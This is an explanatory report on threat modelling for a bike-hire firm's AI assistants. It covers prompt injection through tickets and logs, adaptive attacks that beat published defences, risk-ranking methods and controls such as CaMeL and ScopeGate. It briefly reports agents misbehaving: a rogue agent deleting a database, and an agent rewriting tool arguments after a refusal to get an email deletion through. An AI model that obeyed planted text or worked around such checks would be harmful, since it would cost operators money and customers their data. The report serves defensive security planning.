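- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three within one session. If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the company needs another reliable way to validate them.

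Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that a spam message could cause to forward the user's private mail. The user can block this attack with any one of three restrictions. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or wait for the user's approval before sending a message to anyone not marked as trusted. An agent can also change configuration during a session. For example, it might research something on the open web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

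Both of the hire company's entrances have all three properties, so both fail. The support worker in the staff channel does not count as supervision, because she asked for a summary and would not see a refund until after the payment.

A design can pass the test and still be dangerous, partly because "sensitive" is a matter of judgement. Suppose the company builds a separate pricing assistant that reads weather sites, sets prices and cannot see any customer data. It has properties A and C. If the team takes B to mean only private data, the assistant passes, and whoever controls the weather site may be able to set every price to zero, costing the company up to £6,000 in a day. The assistant fails the test only if the team counts the price system itself as sensitive.

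Stored notes cause another problem, because the rule applies to one session at a time. A session that reads tickets and saves notes might look acceptable if it cannot reach customer data or live services. A later session that reads only internal notes and changes prices looks like a safe combination of B and C. Together, the two sessions let an outsider's ticket influence prices through the notes. The team can prevent this by treating notes as untrustworthy whenever a session that reads outsiders' text can edit them.

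Meta says that the rule does not address an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or false statements in its replies. It also warns that a design that follows the rule can fail when a user confirms a warning without reading it. Evoke Security (2025), which sells security products, goes further and says that the approval option moves the burden to the user, "which we know fails". That overstates the case, since approval can work when requests are rare and clear. But the AIOpsDoom results show that the engineer may be reading a well-argued proposal that the attacker shaped.

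### Defences against attackers who adapt

Many products promise to detect injected text or train the model to ignore it, and their developers often report that almost no attacks succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examines whether those results would hold if the attacker knew about the defence and kept adjusting the text until the attack worked.

The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose 12 published defences. Some guarded against injection and others against users who try to get forbidden content from a model. Broadly, each attack program generated a text, scored how close it came to succeeding, and used the score to choose the next one. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition.

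Most of the 12 defences failed against more than 90% of the adaptive attacks. Two methods that emphasise the user's instructions, by marking parts of the context or repeating the request, had let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but both let through more than 95% in the adaptive search. For a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four detectors failed against more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth failed against 71%. In a subset of cases that both the search program and the human competitors attacked, the program succeeded in 69% and the people, taken together, succeeded in all.

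Nasr and colleagues tested attacks under conditions that favoured the attacker, with plenty of computing power and, in the detector tests, access to the detector's confidence score. Ji and colleagues defend using simpler attacks in evaluations, arguing that real attackers usually have limited resources and know little about the target. Someone who wants a free £450 bicycle probably won't spend days on optimisation. But he may not have to, because an attacker can practise on his own account with the same commercial model, and others can reuse a text that works. Simple tests therefore give a reasonable idea of the risk from casual attackers, but not from determined ones.

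Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. In a threat model, a supplier's figure therefore needs a description of the attacker beside it, because 1% against known attacks is a very different result from 1% against people who had a week to beat the supplier's system.

### From one attempt to a campaign

An attacker can usually try more than once, so even a low success rate per attempt can leave a large risk. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, that is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

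Developers now publish rates for one attempt and for several in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The table compares some measured campaign rates with the formula's predictions. All the measurements, including those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, come from Anthropic's cards by way of other publications. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, in The Decoder, covers Opus 4.5, VentureBeat covers Opus 4.6, and the Japanese site TechFeed covers Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

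| Model | One attempt | Campaign, as measured | Campaign, if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 attempts; 63% in 100 | 38%; 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

The last three rows come from the same benchmark, which TechFeed describes as 28 scenarios with 1,130 attacks. The first two rows come from other tests, so the table does not show how much the models improved between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.

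In every row, the campaign succeeded far more often than a single attempt but less often than the formula predicts, probably because some targets are much weaker than others. Suppose every attempt succeeds against one company in 100 and no attempt succeeds against the other 99. The average success rate per attempt is 1%, but an attacker who picks one company at random and tries 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success, compared with the 63% the formula predicts. Real cases lie somewhere in between, and the hire company does not know how weak its own set-up is.

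The formula can also underestimate the chance of a successful attack. It assumes that the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, but the adaptive attackers in the study by Nasr and colleagues improved with each failure. The team can use 63% as a rough planning figure, but not as a forecast or an upper limit.

The number of attempts depends on how easy they are to make and to notice. If the hire company receives 400 tickets a week, ten hostile tickets a week make up only 2.5% of the total, and an attacker could send 100 in ten weeks without standing out. David C expects attackers to need time to refine their text, and suggests watching for failed tool calls as an early sign. An attacker who doesn't care which company he hits can send one text to 10,000 companies. At an average success rate of 1%, he can expect 100 successes, whether or not the attempts are independent.

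### Whether the weakness can be removed

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that developers may never fully remove prompt injection, because a model does not separate instructions from data. He is especially wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. He also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

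He also describes the history of SQL injection, which had a complete remedy. Security researchers described the problem in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after companies had built many websites without protection. It took about a decade of break-ins before better defaults made the attacks rare. He fears a similar wave as companies add language models to most of their applications, this time without a complete remedy.

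The strongest counterargument rests on newer measurements. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. In the benchmark with 15 attempts, Opus 5's attack success rate was 2.0%, a tenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate among other developers' models, at 16.5%. These differences are large enough to affect which model a company should rent.

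Much of the improvement comes from software around the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 in the browser succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without the additional safeguards and 0.5% with them. Anthropic reported that improved safeguards cut the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 in its browser extension from 8.0% to 1.4%, against an attacker who had 100 attempts in each environment. A company that rents a model and builds its own application needs to ask whether those safeguards are included.

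If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real situations, a score of zero would still allow a true rate as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. They are not a random sample, since Anthropic chose to publish a test of its own product. Comparable figures are scarce. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reported only on known attacks against connectors, the links between a model and other services. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes an earlier 1% success rate for attacks as a meaningful risk.

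These findings are compatible with David C's argument that nobody can guarantee safety. The system cards show that attacks are succeeding less often in the situations that developers test. Schneier also considers general prevention impossible but sees rapid progress in specific cases. A study of Opus 5 and its safeguards as demanding as that of Nasr and colleagues would show how much of the progress holds up against a determined attacker.

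When the assistant does not need to read outsiders' text, system design can protect it more than a better model can. Pasquini and colleagues built a telemetry filter that replaces the visitor-controlled parts of each log line with neutral labels such as "User 12". When they repeated their attacks with the filter in place, none succeeded, and the agents did their normal work about as well as before. The filter depends on finding every place where visitors' text gets in, and it does not protect against a malicious tool. Other designs let untrusted text in but keep it away from tool calls.

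The hire company could use the same filter on its service logs, because an engineer rarely needs the exact username that a stranger typed. It can't do this with tickets, because customers have to be able to report problems such as faulty brakes in their own words, and the assistant has to read what they write.

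## Ranking the threats

The hire company's list of threats now includes wrong prices, deleted bookings, impostors, planted text and suppliers whose updates reach every session. The team can't deal with all of them at once, so it has to rank them, and different methods can produce different orders. To compare the methods, the team picks six scenarios and estimates how many events to expect in a year for each and what an average event would cost before the company adds any controls.

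| Scenario | Events a year | Loss per event | What makes up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Wrong price at every station after an unclear instruction | 6 | £1,500 | Half price for half a day |
| B. Destructive query on the live database | 0.1 | £120,000 | Ten days closed (£60,000), 15 days' work for 12 staff (£36,000), refunds on 200 annual passes (£24,000) |
| C. Refund triggered by text planted in a ticket | 40 | £80 | The refund |
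| D. Accounts taken over through a changed email | 2 | £4,000 | Eight stolen bicycles (£3,600), 16 hours of staff time (£400) |
| E. Mass refunds from a stolen staff session | 0.05 | £60,000 | 500 refunds of £120 |
| F. Malicious tool update | 0.01 | £250,000 | The losses in B and E, plus £70,000 for lawyers and for telling 60,000 customers |

The inventory listed the loss from a deleted database as only £10,800. That estimate assumed the reporting account could not delete the backups, but the team has since found that it can.

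### A grid of high, medium and low

A risk matrix is a grid with frequency along one side and severity along the other. The team places each threat in a cell, which determines its priority. The *Risk Rating Methodology* from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, includes a three-by-three version. In OWASP's grid, a threat has medium overall severity if its likelihood is low and its impact is high, if its likelihood is high and its impact is low, or if both are medium.

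Suppose the hire company calls a frequency low if it is below one event a year and high if it is above 12, and a loss low if it is below £1,000 and high if it is above £50,000. Scenarios A and D are then medium on both measures, C has high frequency and low loss, and B, E and F have low frequency and high loss. All six come out as medium on the grid, so the team still can't rank them.

Risk matrices can give very different risks the same rating, which *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) calls range compression. Cox finds that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

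A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose a fault in the overnight card run happens nine times in ten years and costs the company £45,000 each time. Its frequency is low and its loss is medium, so its severity on OWASP's grid is low, below all six scenarios. But it costs an average of £40,500 a year, while F, rated medium, costs £2,500. Moving the boundaries would correct this pair but create errors elsewhere, because each cell covers a range of frequencies and losses whose products differ widely.

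Cox goes further and argues that a matrix can do worse than chance when severe events are rare and mild ones common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out his example, in which frequency equals a constant *z* minus severity. If *z* is 0.75 and the matrix divides both scales at 0.5, a risk with a severity of 0.375 also has a frequency of 0.375. It is rated low because both values are low, and their product is about 0.14. A risk with a severity of 0.7 has a frequency of 0.05 and a product of only 0.035, but it is rated medium. Every low-rated risk in this example is larger than every medium-rated one. Someone who used the matrix to pick the larger of a low-rated and a medium-rated risk would always be wrong, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

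Real risks rarely lie on such a neat line, so Vatanpour and colleagues tested the argument on 12 infections that blood transfusions can carry. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, which met Cox's condition. The low category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but the matrix separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly. It ranked risks in the wrong order only after the researchers added four artificial cases from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that the problem is real but limited in practice for these infections.

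In the hire company's six scenarios, too, the more frequent events tend to cause smaller losses (rank correlation −0.94). This pattern is probably common, because organisations usually work hardest to prevent the events that would hurt them most. Cox, quoted by Wolters Kluwer, accepts that matrices can be very useful when probability and consequence rise together, but suspects that one may commonly fall as the other rises.

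People who defend matrices mostly point to their use in meetings. Julian Talbot (2018), who also lists Cox's objections, finds them very effective for getting timely results in a facilitated workshop. Vatanpour and colleagues also think that filling in a matrix can start a valuable discussion among operational staff, as long as the result is only one input to the decision. At the hire company, an engineer who rates the deletion as low may learn about the backups from a colleague.

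Some of the damage is easy to avoid. Vatanpour and colleagues describe an approach to drinking-water safety in Alberta, Canada, that gives each category a number and multiplies frequency by consequence to place a risk in the grid. The hire company can likewise write down its estimates of frequency and consequence before anybody chooses a colour. It then keeps the numbers and can still use the grid as a picture.

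### Scoring sixteen factors

OWASP's method replaces the single guess at likelihood with eight factors, each scored from 0 to 9. Four cover the attackers' skill, motive, opportunity and number. The other four cover the weakness, including how easily attackers could find and exploit it and whether anyone would notice. The likelihood is the average of the eight scores. Impact has four technical factors and four business factors, and OWASP prefers the average of the business factors when a team has good information about them. Averages below 3 are low, those from 3 to below 6 are medium, and the rest are high. The team then enters the likelihood and impact ratings in the grid.

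For scenario C, the team gives the attacker 3 for some technical skill, 4 for a possible reward, 9 for needing no access, and 9 because anyone on the internet could try. The weakness gets 7 because it is easy to find, 5 because it is easy to exploit, 9 because the technique is public knowledge, and 8 because the company logs tool calls but doesn't review them. These eight scores average 6.75, a high likelihood. The business scores are 3 for a minor effect on profit, 1 for minimal damage to reputation, 2 for a minor breach of rules, and 3 for one person's data. They average 2.25, a low impact. Together, these give a medium severity, as in the simple matrix, but a colleague can now challenge each score separately.

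The scheme works badly for scenario A because its likelihood factors assume an attacker. An honest operator scores 1 for having no technical skill, 1 for having nothing to gain, 4 for needing staff access and 4 for being an internal user. These four scores average 2.5, which is low, although the company expects the mistake six times a year. Lack of skill lowers her score when it should probably raise it. Asking how easily she could discover the weakness also makes little sense, because she isn't looking for one.

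Averaging can also hide the factor that matters most. A loss that bankrupts the company scores 9 for financial damage, but if the other three business scores are 1, 2 and 3, the average is 3.75 and the impact is rated medium.

OWASP lets teams add factors, such as loss of life, and give some factors more weight. It suggests tuning the scores until they match a team of experts' ratings. Tuning makes the results more acceptable, but the scheme will leave out operators if the experts have forgotten about them. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) sets the harder test of checking a model's predictions against what happens. According to the blog, simple scoring models that pass can outperform intuition, but many common ones are used without any validation. OWASP refers readers to more mature methods, including NIST's guide.

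### Expected annual loss

Expected annual loss is the number of events expected in a year multiplied by their average cost. By the same reasoning, OWASP notes that a $100,000 control to prevent $2,000 of fraud a year would take 50 years to pay for itself.

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for building such estimates by splitting the frequency of losses into the number of attempts and the share of attempts that succeed. For scenario C, the team assumes 800 hostile tickets a year, or about 15 of the 400 tickets that arrive each week, and a success rate of 5%, which gives 40 refunds a year. Someone who doubts that total can say whether the number of attempts or the success rate looks wrong.

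FAIR also asks for ranges instead of single values. The last column below shows how far each result moves when only the frequency changes.

| Scenario | Calculation | Expected annual loss | Plausible events a year | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B. Destructive query | 0.1 × £120,000 | £12,000 | 0.02 to 0.5 | £2,400 to £60,000 |
| A. Wrong price | 6 × £1,500 | £9,000 | 3 to 12 | £4,500 to £18,000 |
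| D. Account takeovers | 2 × £4,000 | £8,000 | 0.5 to 8 | £2,000 to £32,000 |
| C. Planted text | 40 × £80 | £3,200 | 10 to 160 | £800 to £12,800 |
| E. Stolen session | 0.05 × £60,000 | £3,000 | 0.01 to 0.25 | £600 to £15,000 |
| F. Malicious update | 0.01 × £250,000 | £2,500 | 0.001 to 0.1 | £250 to £25,000 |

The total is £37,700 a year, and A and B make up 56% of it. These figures are averages over many years. B would cost nothing in about nine years out of ten, but a single deletion would cost £120,000.

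Unlike matrix ratings, these figures can be added up and compared with the price of a control. They also look more certain than they are, because the £12,000 depends on a guess that a deletion happens once in ten years.

### Where the frequencies come from

The company's own records are the best source of data on frequent events. Scenario A assumes 130 wrong changes a year, and the team expects six of them to affect every station's price. A few months of checked changes would show whether these figures are roughly right. The records include only problems that somebody noticed, so the team should also check a random sample of changes that nobody complained about.

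A clean record is weak evidence about how often a rare event happens. If events occur independently at a steady rate, *n* years without one are compatible with a rate of up to about 3/*n* a year, at the 95% confidence level. One year without a deletion is therefore compatible with up to about three a year. The company would need 40 clean years to show that B happens less than 0.075 times a year.

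Published incidents can show that an event is possible and what damage it did. The PocketOS deletion is a good reason to include B and to ask about backups, but it can't be used to estimate how often such deletions happen.

Breach surveys can supply one if they also cover companies that had no breach. They are most useful for E, since thieves were stealing staff sessions long before chat assistants existed. But a survey may include all kinds of break-ins at firms of all sizes, so the team has to adjust the figure and write down why.

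Tests can help with events that are too rare or too new to appear in the records. Suppose staff use "run SQL" 2,000 times a year and the team runs 1,000 realistic requests on a copy of the database. Even if the assistant deletes nothing, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% of requests, or six deletions a year, so this result wouldn't narrow B's range. One deletion would be much more informative, because it would suggest about two a year, four times the top of the range.

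When none of these sources gives an answer, the team has to use judgement. It helps if several people write down a range separately before they discuss it, so that the others don't just adopt the most senior person's guess.

### OWASP's list for 2026

OWASP also ranks threats for the whole industry in its Top 10 for LLM Applications. Earlier editions relied on expert judgement. OWASP (2026) says the new edition tests that judgement against real incidents. The project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. According to ReversingLabs, which interviewed the project's co-chair Steve Wilson, 6,639 of them had enough detail for classification software to sort.

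The practitioners' vote still counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter, because the project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of people. The data can move an entry if it differs greatly from the vote, but it cannot reorder the whole list.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes it as a weakness that lets a system take damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output. The main causes are too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. The hire company's reporting account, which can delete bookings, is an example.

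The usual explanation for the rise is that companies have changed what they build. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, whereas agents with memory, tools and permissions are now the norm. Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity says in OWASP's announcement that the voters' judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this entry. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) makes the same claim but elsewhere names sensitive information disclosure as the only entry where the two fully agree. The method also changed between editions, so the three-place rise doesn't reliably show how much the danger grew.

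Larry Maccherone of Lumenize doubts the ranking, arguing that a system needs agency to find and repair its own faults. That is a reason to object to one remedy, removing permissions, but it isn't evidence about how often excessive permissions have caused harm.

The vote and the incident data differed most on two other entries. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. They ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident data, and it ended up seventh. Misinformation can affect systems as well as readers because, as Invicti points out, a wrong answer that leads to a tool call becomes a wrong action. Scenario A could start that way.

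The list mainly helps the hire company check for missing threats. It ranks categories across all kinds of applications and doesn't show how often each occurs at any one company. The categories also overlap. Scenario C involves both prompt injection and excessive agency, so its place in the list depends on which one the person sorting it considers the cause.

### What incident collections miss

An event reaches a public collection only if someone notices it, recognises what happened and reports it, and each step makes some threats more likely to be included than others. Account takeovers leave angry victims, and Meta had to notify state attorneys general about the ones at Instagram. A shop that charges half price for an afternoon may tell nobody. A collection could therefore contain hundreds of cases like D and none like A, even if A is more common.

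OWASP explains the low count for prompt injection by saying that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (report quoted in Infosecurity Magazine). That is plausible, but the incident data alone cannot confirm it, because a well-defended threat and a rare one both produce few reports. The count may also be low because successful injections, like the refunds in scenario C, can look like ordinary activity.

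Public attention affects the counts too. Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas* collects 36 cases, 20 from real incidents and 16 from research. It concludes that tool abuse and supply-chain attacks seem to be the most important current risks because it found the most public reports about them, six for each. The firm chose the cases from reports it considered outstanding and relevant, and two more conference talks about another risk could have changed the order.

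Rankings drawn from collections of incidents also depend on how somebody sorted the cases. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario), a separate list for more autonomous systems, gives the Amazon Q incident as an example of tool misuse and the Replit deletion as an example of a rogue agent. But Amazon Q would fit equally well under the list's supply chain heading, since the attacker's code arrived in an official update, and Replit could count as tool misuse. Two people who sort 7,000 records differently in this way can get different top threats from the same events.

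The team can still use a collection of reported cases to look for scenarios it has missed and to estimate what an event costs. It should not treat a threat's share of those cases as the threat's frequency. If 5% of the reports concern malicious updates, that doesn't mean the hire company has a 5% chance of receiving one.

### When the order is uncertain

Scenario B's rank depends on how often deletions happen, which nobody has measured. With the other scenarios at their central estimates, one deletion every 50 years would cost £2,400 a year and rank B last, while one every two years would cost £60,000 a year and rank it first by a wide margin, with a cost above the current total for all six scenarios.

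B overtakes A at 0.075 deletions a year (£9,000 divided by £120,000), or about one every 13 years. The team only has to judge whether deletions will happen more often than that, which is easier than estimating their exact frequency. If it assumes that each range in the table has a 90% chance of containing the true frequency, and that the frequencies follow a lognormal distribution, which suits estimates that may be wrong by a large factor, the probability that B costs more than A is about 61%. That is too close to 50% to support a firm ranking.

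B's wide range also raises its average frequency, because the true frequency could be 0.4 above the central estimate but only 0.08 below it. Under the same assumption, the average is about 0.16 deletions a year, which would cost roughly £19,000. The team keeps £12,000 in its table because colleagues can check it easily, and writes the range beside it.

The exact order often makes no difference, and two groups are enough for planning. A, B and D all need attention soon, and the £700 difference between C and F is meaningless because each estimate could be wrong by a factor of four or more. If a threat would take an hour to remove, the team should remove it rather than debate its rank. More research is worthwhile only where a better estimate could change what the company does. In this table, B is the first threat to research.

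The company should also look separately at losses it could not survive. With £100,000 in the bank, it could cover A's annual cost for 11 years but could not pay for one deletion. Expected annual loss gives a pound lost in a small mistake the same weight as a pound lost in a bankruptcy, so B may deserve first place even if A costs more on average.

A ranked list of threats is also not enough to decide which measures to fund. Cox (2009) explains in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* that working down a list until the money runs out can miss the set of measures that reduces risk most when the benefits of different measures are uncertain and correlated. For example, threats C and E both depend on the refund tool, so one measure could reduce both, even though each looks minor on its own.

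### Errors that distort the order

**Ranking threats by vividness** can put F above A, a dull mistake that costs more than three times as much a year. F involves a hostile stranger tampering with a trusted update, which is easy to remember, especially for anyone who has just read about Amazon Q. Asking for a frequency and a loss before anyone describes the scenario in detail makes this error less likely.

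**Leaving out the operator.** Nobody intends harm in A, and B can begin with an employee who asks the assistant to tidy up old records. A ranking limited to attacks would include only the other four scenarios, with a combined expected loss of £16,700 a year, and D would come first. The company would then spend its money on identity checks, even though more than half of the expected loss came from people who had logged in correctly.

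A ranking that ignores customers' losses can understate a threat. In D, customers pay for the stolen bicycles unless the company refunds them. If the team counts only its own £400 of staff time per event, D costs £800 a year and drops from third place to last, although the thefts are just as harmful. The team keeps a separate list of harms it could not price, such as an injury from faulty brakes, and a named person decides how urgent they are.

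**Treating the unmeasured as rare.** Someone who finds no planted refunds in the records may enter a frequency of zero for C, even though nobody has looked for any. OWASP's scheme handles this better than many spreadsheets because it gives a weakness a higher likelihood score when the application logs nothing. The hire company writes "not measured" beside such estimates, uses a wide range, and checks a sample of 200 old refunds against their tickets. If all 200 are genuine, up to about 1.5% of refunds could still be false.

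## Choosing controls and working out what remains

A control can make a harmful event rarer, less damaging, or both. Each control also depends on something, such as a database rule, an accurate record or an attentive employee. The hire company's team sorts its options by what they depend on, starting with controls that would still work if an attacker chose every tool call the model makes.

| Control | What it depends on | Effect on frequency | Effect on loss per event | What it leaves |
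|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the tool | No other tool or credential can make the same change | Zero by that route | None | People make the change by hand, with their own mistakes |
| Narrow the credential | The database or payment system enforces the limit | Zero for forbidden actions | Lower if fewer records are in reach | Misuse of whatever is still allowed |
| Check each call in ordinary code | Accurate records that outsiders cannot edit | Lower | Usually none | Unwanted calls that agree with the records |
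| Limit amounts and rates | The limit counts the right total, and someone reacts when it is reached | Usually none | Capped | Many small losses |
| Preview the change | Someone reads the preview | Lower if they do | None | Errors that look right |
| Make the change reversible | Someone notices in time, and the undo works | None | Lower | Harm done before the undo |
| Ask a person | Attention, knowledge and time | Lower, by an uncertain amount | None | Whatever the person approves without reading |
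| Ask another model | A model that does not repeat the first one's errors | Lower, by an uncertain amount | None | Errors and attacks that get past both models |

Removing a tool is the most reliable of these, but it can move the risk elsewhere. Without "run SQL", engineers at the hire company would run their queries by hand from their own accounts, which have wider rights. The team therefore keeps the tool and restricts what its credential allows. The reporting account will be able to read the booking database but write only to the table that holds the monthly totals.

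The staff channel needs narrower rights too, because the shared credential gives every employee the permissions of all the others. Narasimha recommends exchanging the employee's login token for a narrower one that names both the employee and the assistant. Each tool then permits only the actions that both are allowed to take. At the hire company, this would cut the staff channel's permissions from 96 to the 45 that staff have through their own logins.

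A limit caps the loss from wrong changes if it covers their combined effect, though it doesn't stop the first one. A 10% limit on each price change would still let five cuts in a row take a £4 price down to £2.36, so the company measures every change against the price at the start of the day. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also advises limits on tool calls, retries and spending, since an assistant can get stuck in a loop. Narasimha would add a circuit breaker, which suspends the assistant when its actions run out of control, such as when it keeps restarting the same service.

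Some changes become reversible if the company delays them. A refund currently leaves the company's account at once, but the application could hold it until the evening so that staff can cancel it. A delay only helps if someone checks the pending changes before they take effect. For infrastructure, Narasimha prefers that an assistant submit its change to a shared repository, where someone can review it and restore the earlier version.

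### Permission to use a tool and permission for one call

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) separates permission to use a tool from permission to make a specific call with specific values. For example, giving an assistant a credential that can issue refunds doesn't determine which refunds it should issue.

Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three products that developers use to connect models to tools: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. He examined what happens between the model's request and the tool's execution in a specific version of each. All three restrict which tools a model can request, but by default none checks the requested values against a policy and blocks calls that fail. Stripe's toolkit, for example, passes on the amount and customer that the model supplies, within the limits of the company's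 API key. Developers can add a check or an approval step themselves. The audit covered only public code, so it can't rule out further checks on Stripe's servers.

To demonstrate the gap, he wrote a payout tool for an imaginary merchant and a fixed request to change the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code carried out the request. The demonstration shows what the software does with a bad request, but not how often a model would produce one.

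He then sent the same request through his own program, ScopeGate, which refused it. ScopeGate is ordinary code that sits between the model and the tools and checks each call in a fixed order:

1. The tool must appear in the policy.
2. Restricted values, such as the destination account, must be on an approved list.
3. An amount of money must be a real number between zero and a ceiling.
4. A call that changes something must carry a unique key where the policy requires one, so that a repeated request does not pay twice.
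5. ScopeGate refuses anything that has not passed every check, including a call that causes an error.

The third check is worded that way because of a bug. An early version rejected a call only if the amount was above the ceiling. Software has a special value called NaN, "not a number", for undefined results, and testing whether NaN is above the ceiling returns false, so a call with that amount passed. The hire company should likewise write its rules as conditions that a call must meet, since a list of forbidden cases will miss some.

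ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. In a separate run, a model that received the reason for each refusal made 29 unauthorised attempts over 40 rounds, and all failed. ScopeGate also allowed all ten harmless calls in the main test. These are small tests by the program's only author, and ten harmless calls are too few to reliably show how often it would obstruct real work. The argument for checking values doesn't depend on these scores, because anyone who reads the code can repeat the audit.

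Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even when someone is first writing the policy. If the hire company asked its assistant to compile the list of approved accounts from old tickets, an attacker could add his account to the list by sending a ticket.

The company has 60,000 customers, so a fixed list would not work for its refunds. Its code has to compare each refund call with the booking and payment records, including any earlier refund on the same hire. Those records can't show whether a customer's brakes failed, so someone who invents a fault on her own hire still passes this check.

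Code can also check where a value came from. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that records the text an agent has read and checks later tool calls for copies of it. It can then refuse to send text from a private file to an outside address. In tests, six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios triggered at least one refusal. In one attack, the agent rewrote the arguments after a refusal, and its request to permanently delete emails reached a simulated mailbox. The team doesn't use this method at the hire company, where a support assistant constantly copies text from tickets into replies and would probably trigger many false refusals.

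### Fixing the plan before reading

A different design prevents outsiders' text from adding any tool calls. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed the best-known version, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One of its two models, the planner, receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never the tools' results. It writes a short program that lists the calls to make and the conditions for each, and ordinary software runs it. The other model is quarantined: it reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Its answers go into variables whose contents the planner never receives.

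Suppose a support worker asks for a summary of this morning's tickets. The planner writes a program that reads the tickets, passes them to the quarantined model and displays the summary. If a ticket contains an instruction to refund £120, the summary may be wrong, but the program won't issue the refund because it contains no refund call.

An attacker could still corrupt the data in a planned call, for example by getting his own email address into a message meant for someone else. To counter this, CaMeL gives each value a record of its source and of who may read it, and a policy written in code checks those records just before each tool call. A plan can therefore fail at its last step after the earlier ones have run. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the whole plan before it starts, which would also spare staff from undoing a half-finished job.

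The design makes an assistant less useful. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested it with five models on industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent hands out work to four others. With CaMeL, the models' average completion rate was 21.6 percentage points lower. For the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. Most failures happened because the planner had to commit to a plan before it saw any data, and the need for another step became clear only later.

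Those tests left out the policy checks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching the checks on halves the number of tasks CaMeL completes in a banking benchmark. They also found a gap in CaMeL's record-keeping. When a secret determines whether the program changes a variable, and the program leaves it unchanged, CaMeL doesn't mark the variable as secret, even though its value reveals something about the secret.

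*SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL through AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for *SecureClaw*'s own system. Both *SecureClaw* and *The LLMbda Calculus* present rival designs, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's software to its own test, but Peters-Gill's team includes one of CaMeL's creators. The figures all show that CaMeL substantially reduces the number of tasks completed, though they differ too much to give a single estimate.

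The loss may be greater in operations work. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan because of what it finds. On AgentDyn's own benchmark, where all 60 tasks require this, CaMeL's usefulness dropped severely. The steps of a ticket summary are the same every morning, but an engineer who asks why the unlock service keeps failing can't say beforehand which logs the assistant will need. The hire company could set the plan in advance for summaries and reports, and use an assistant that can read but not write for fault-finding.

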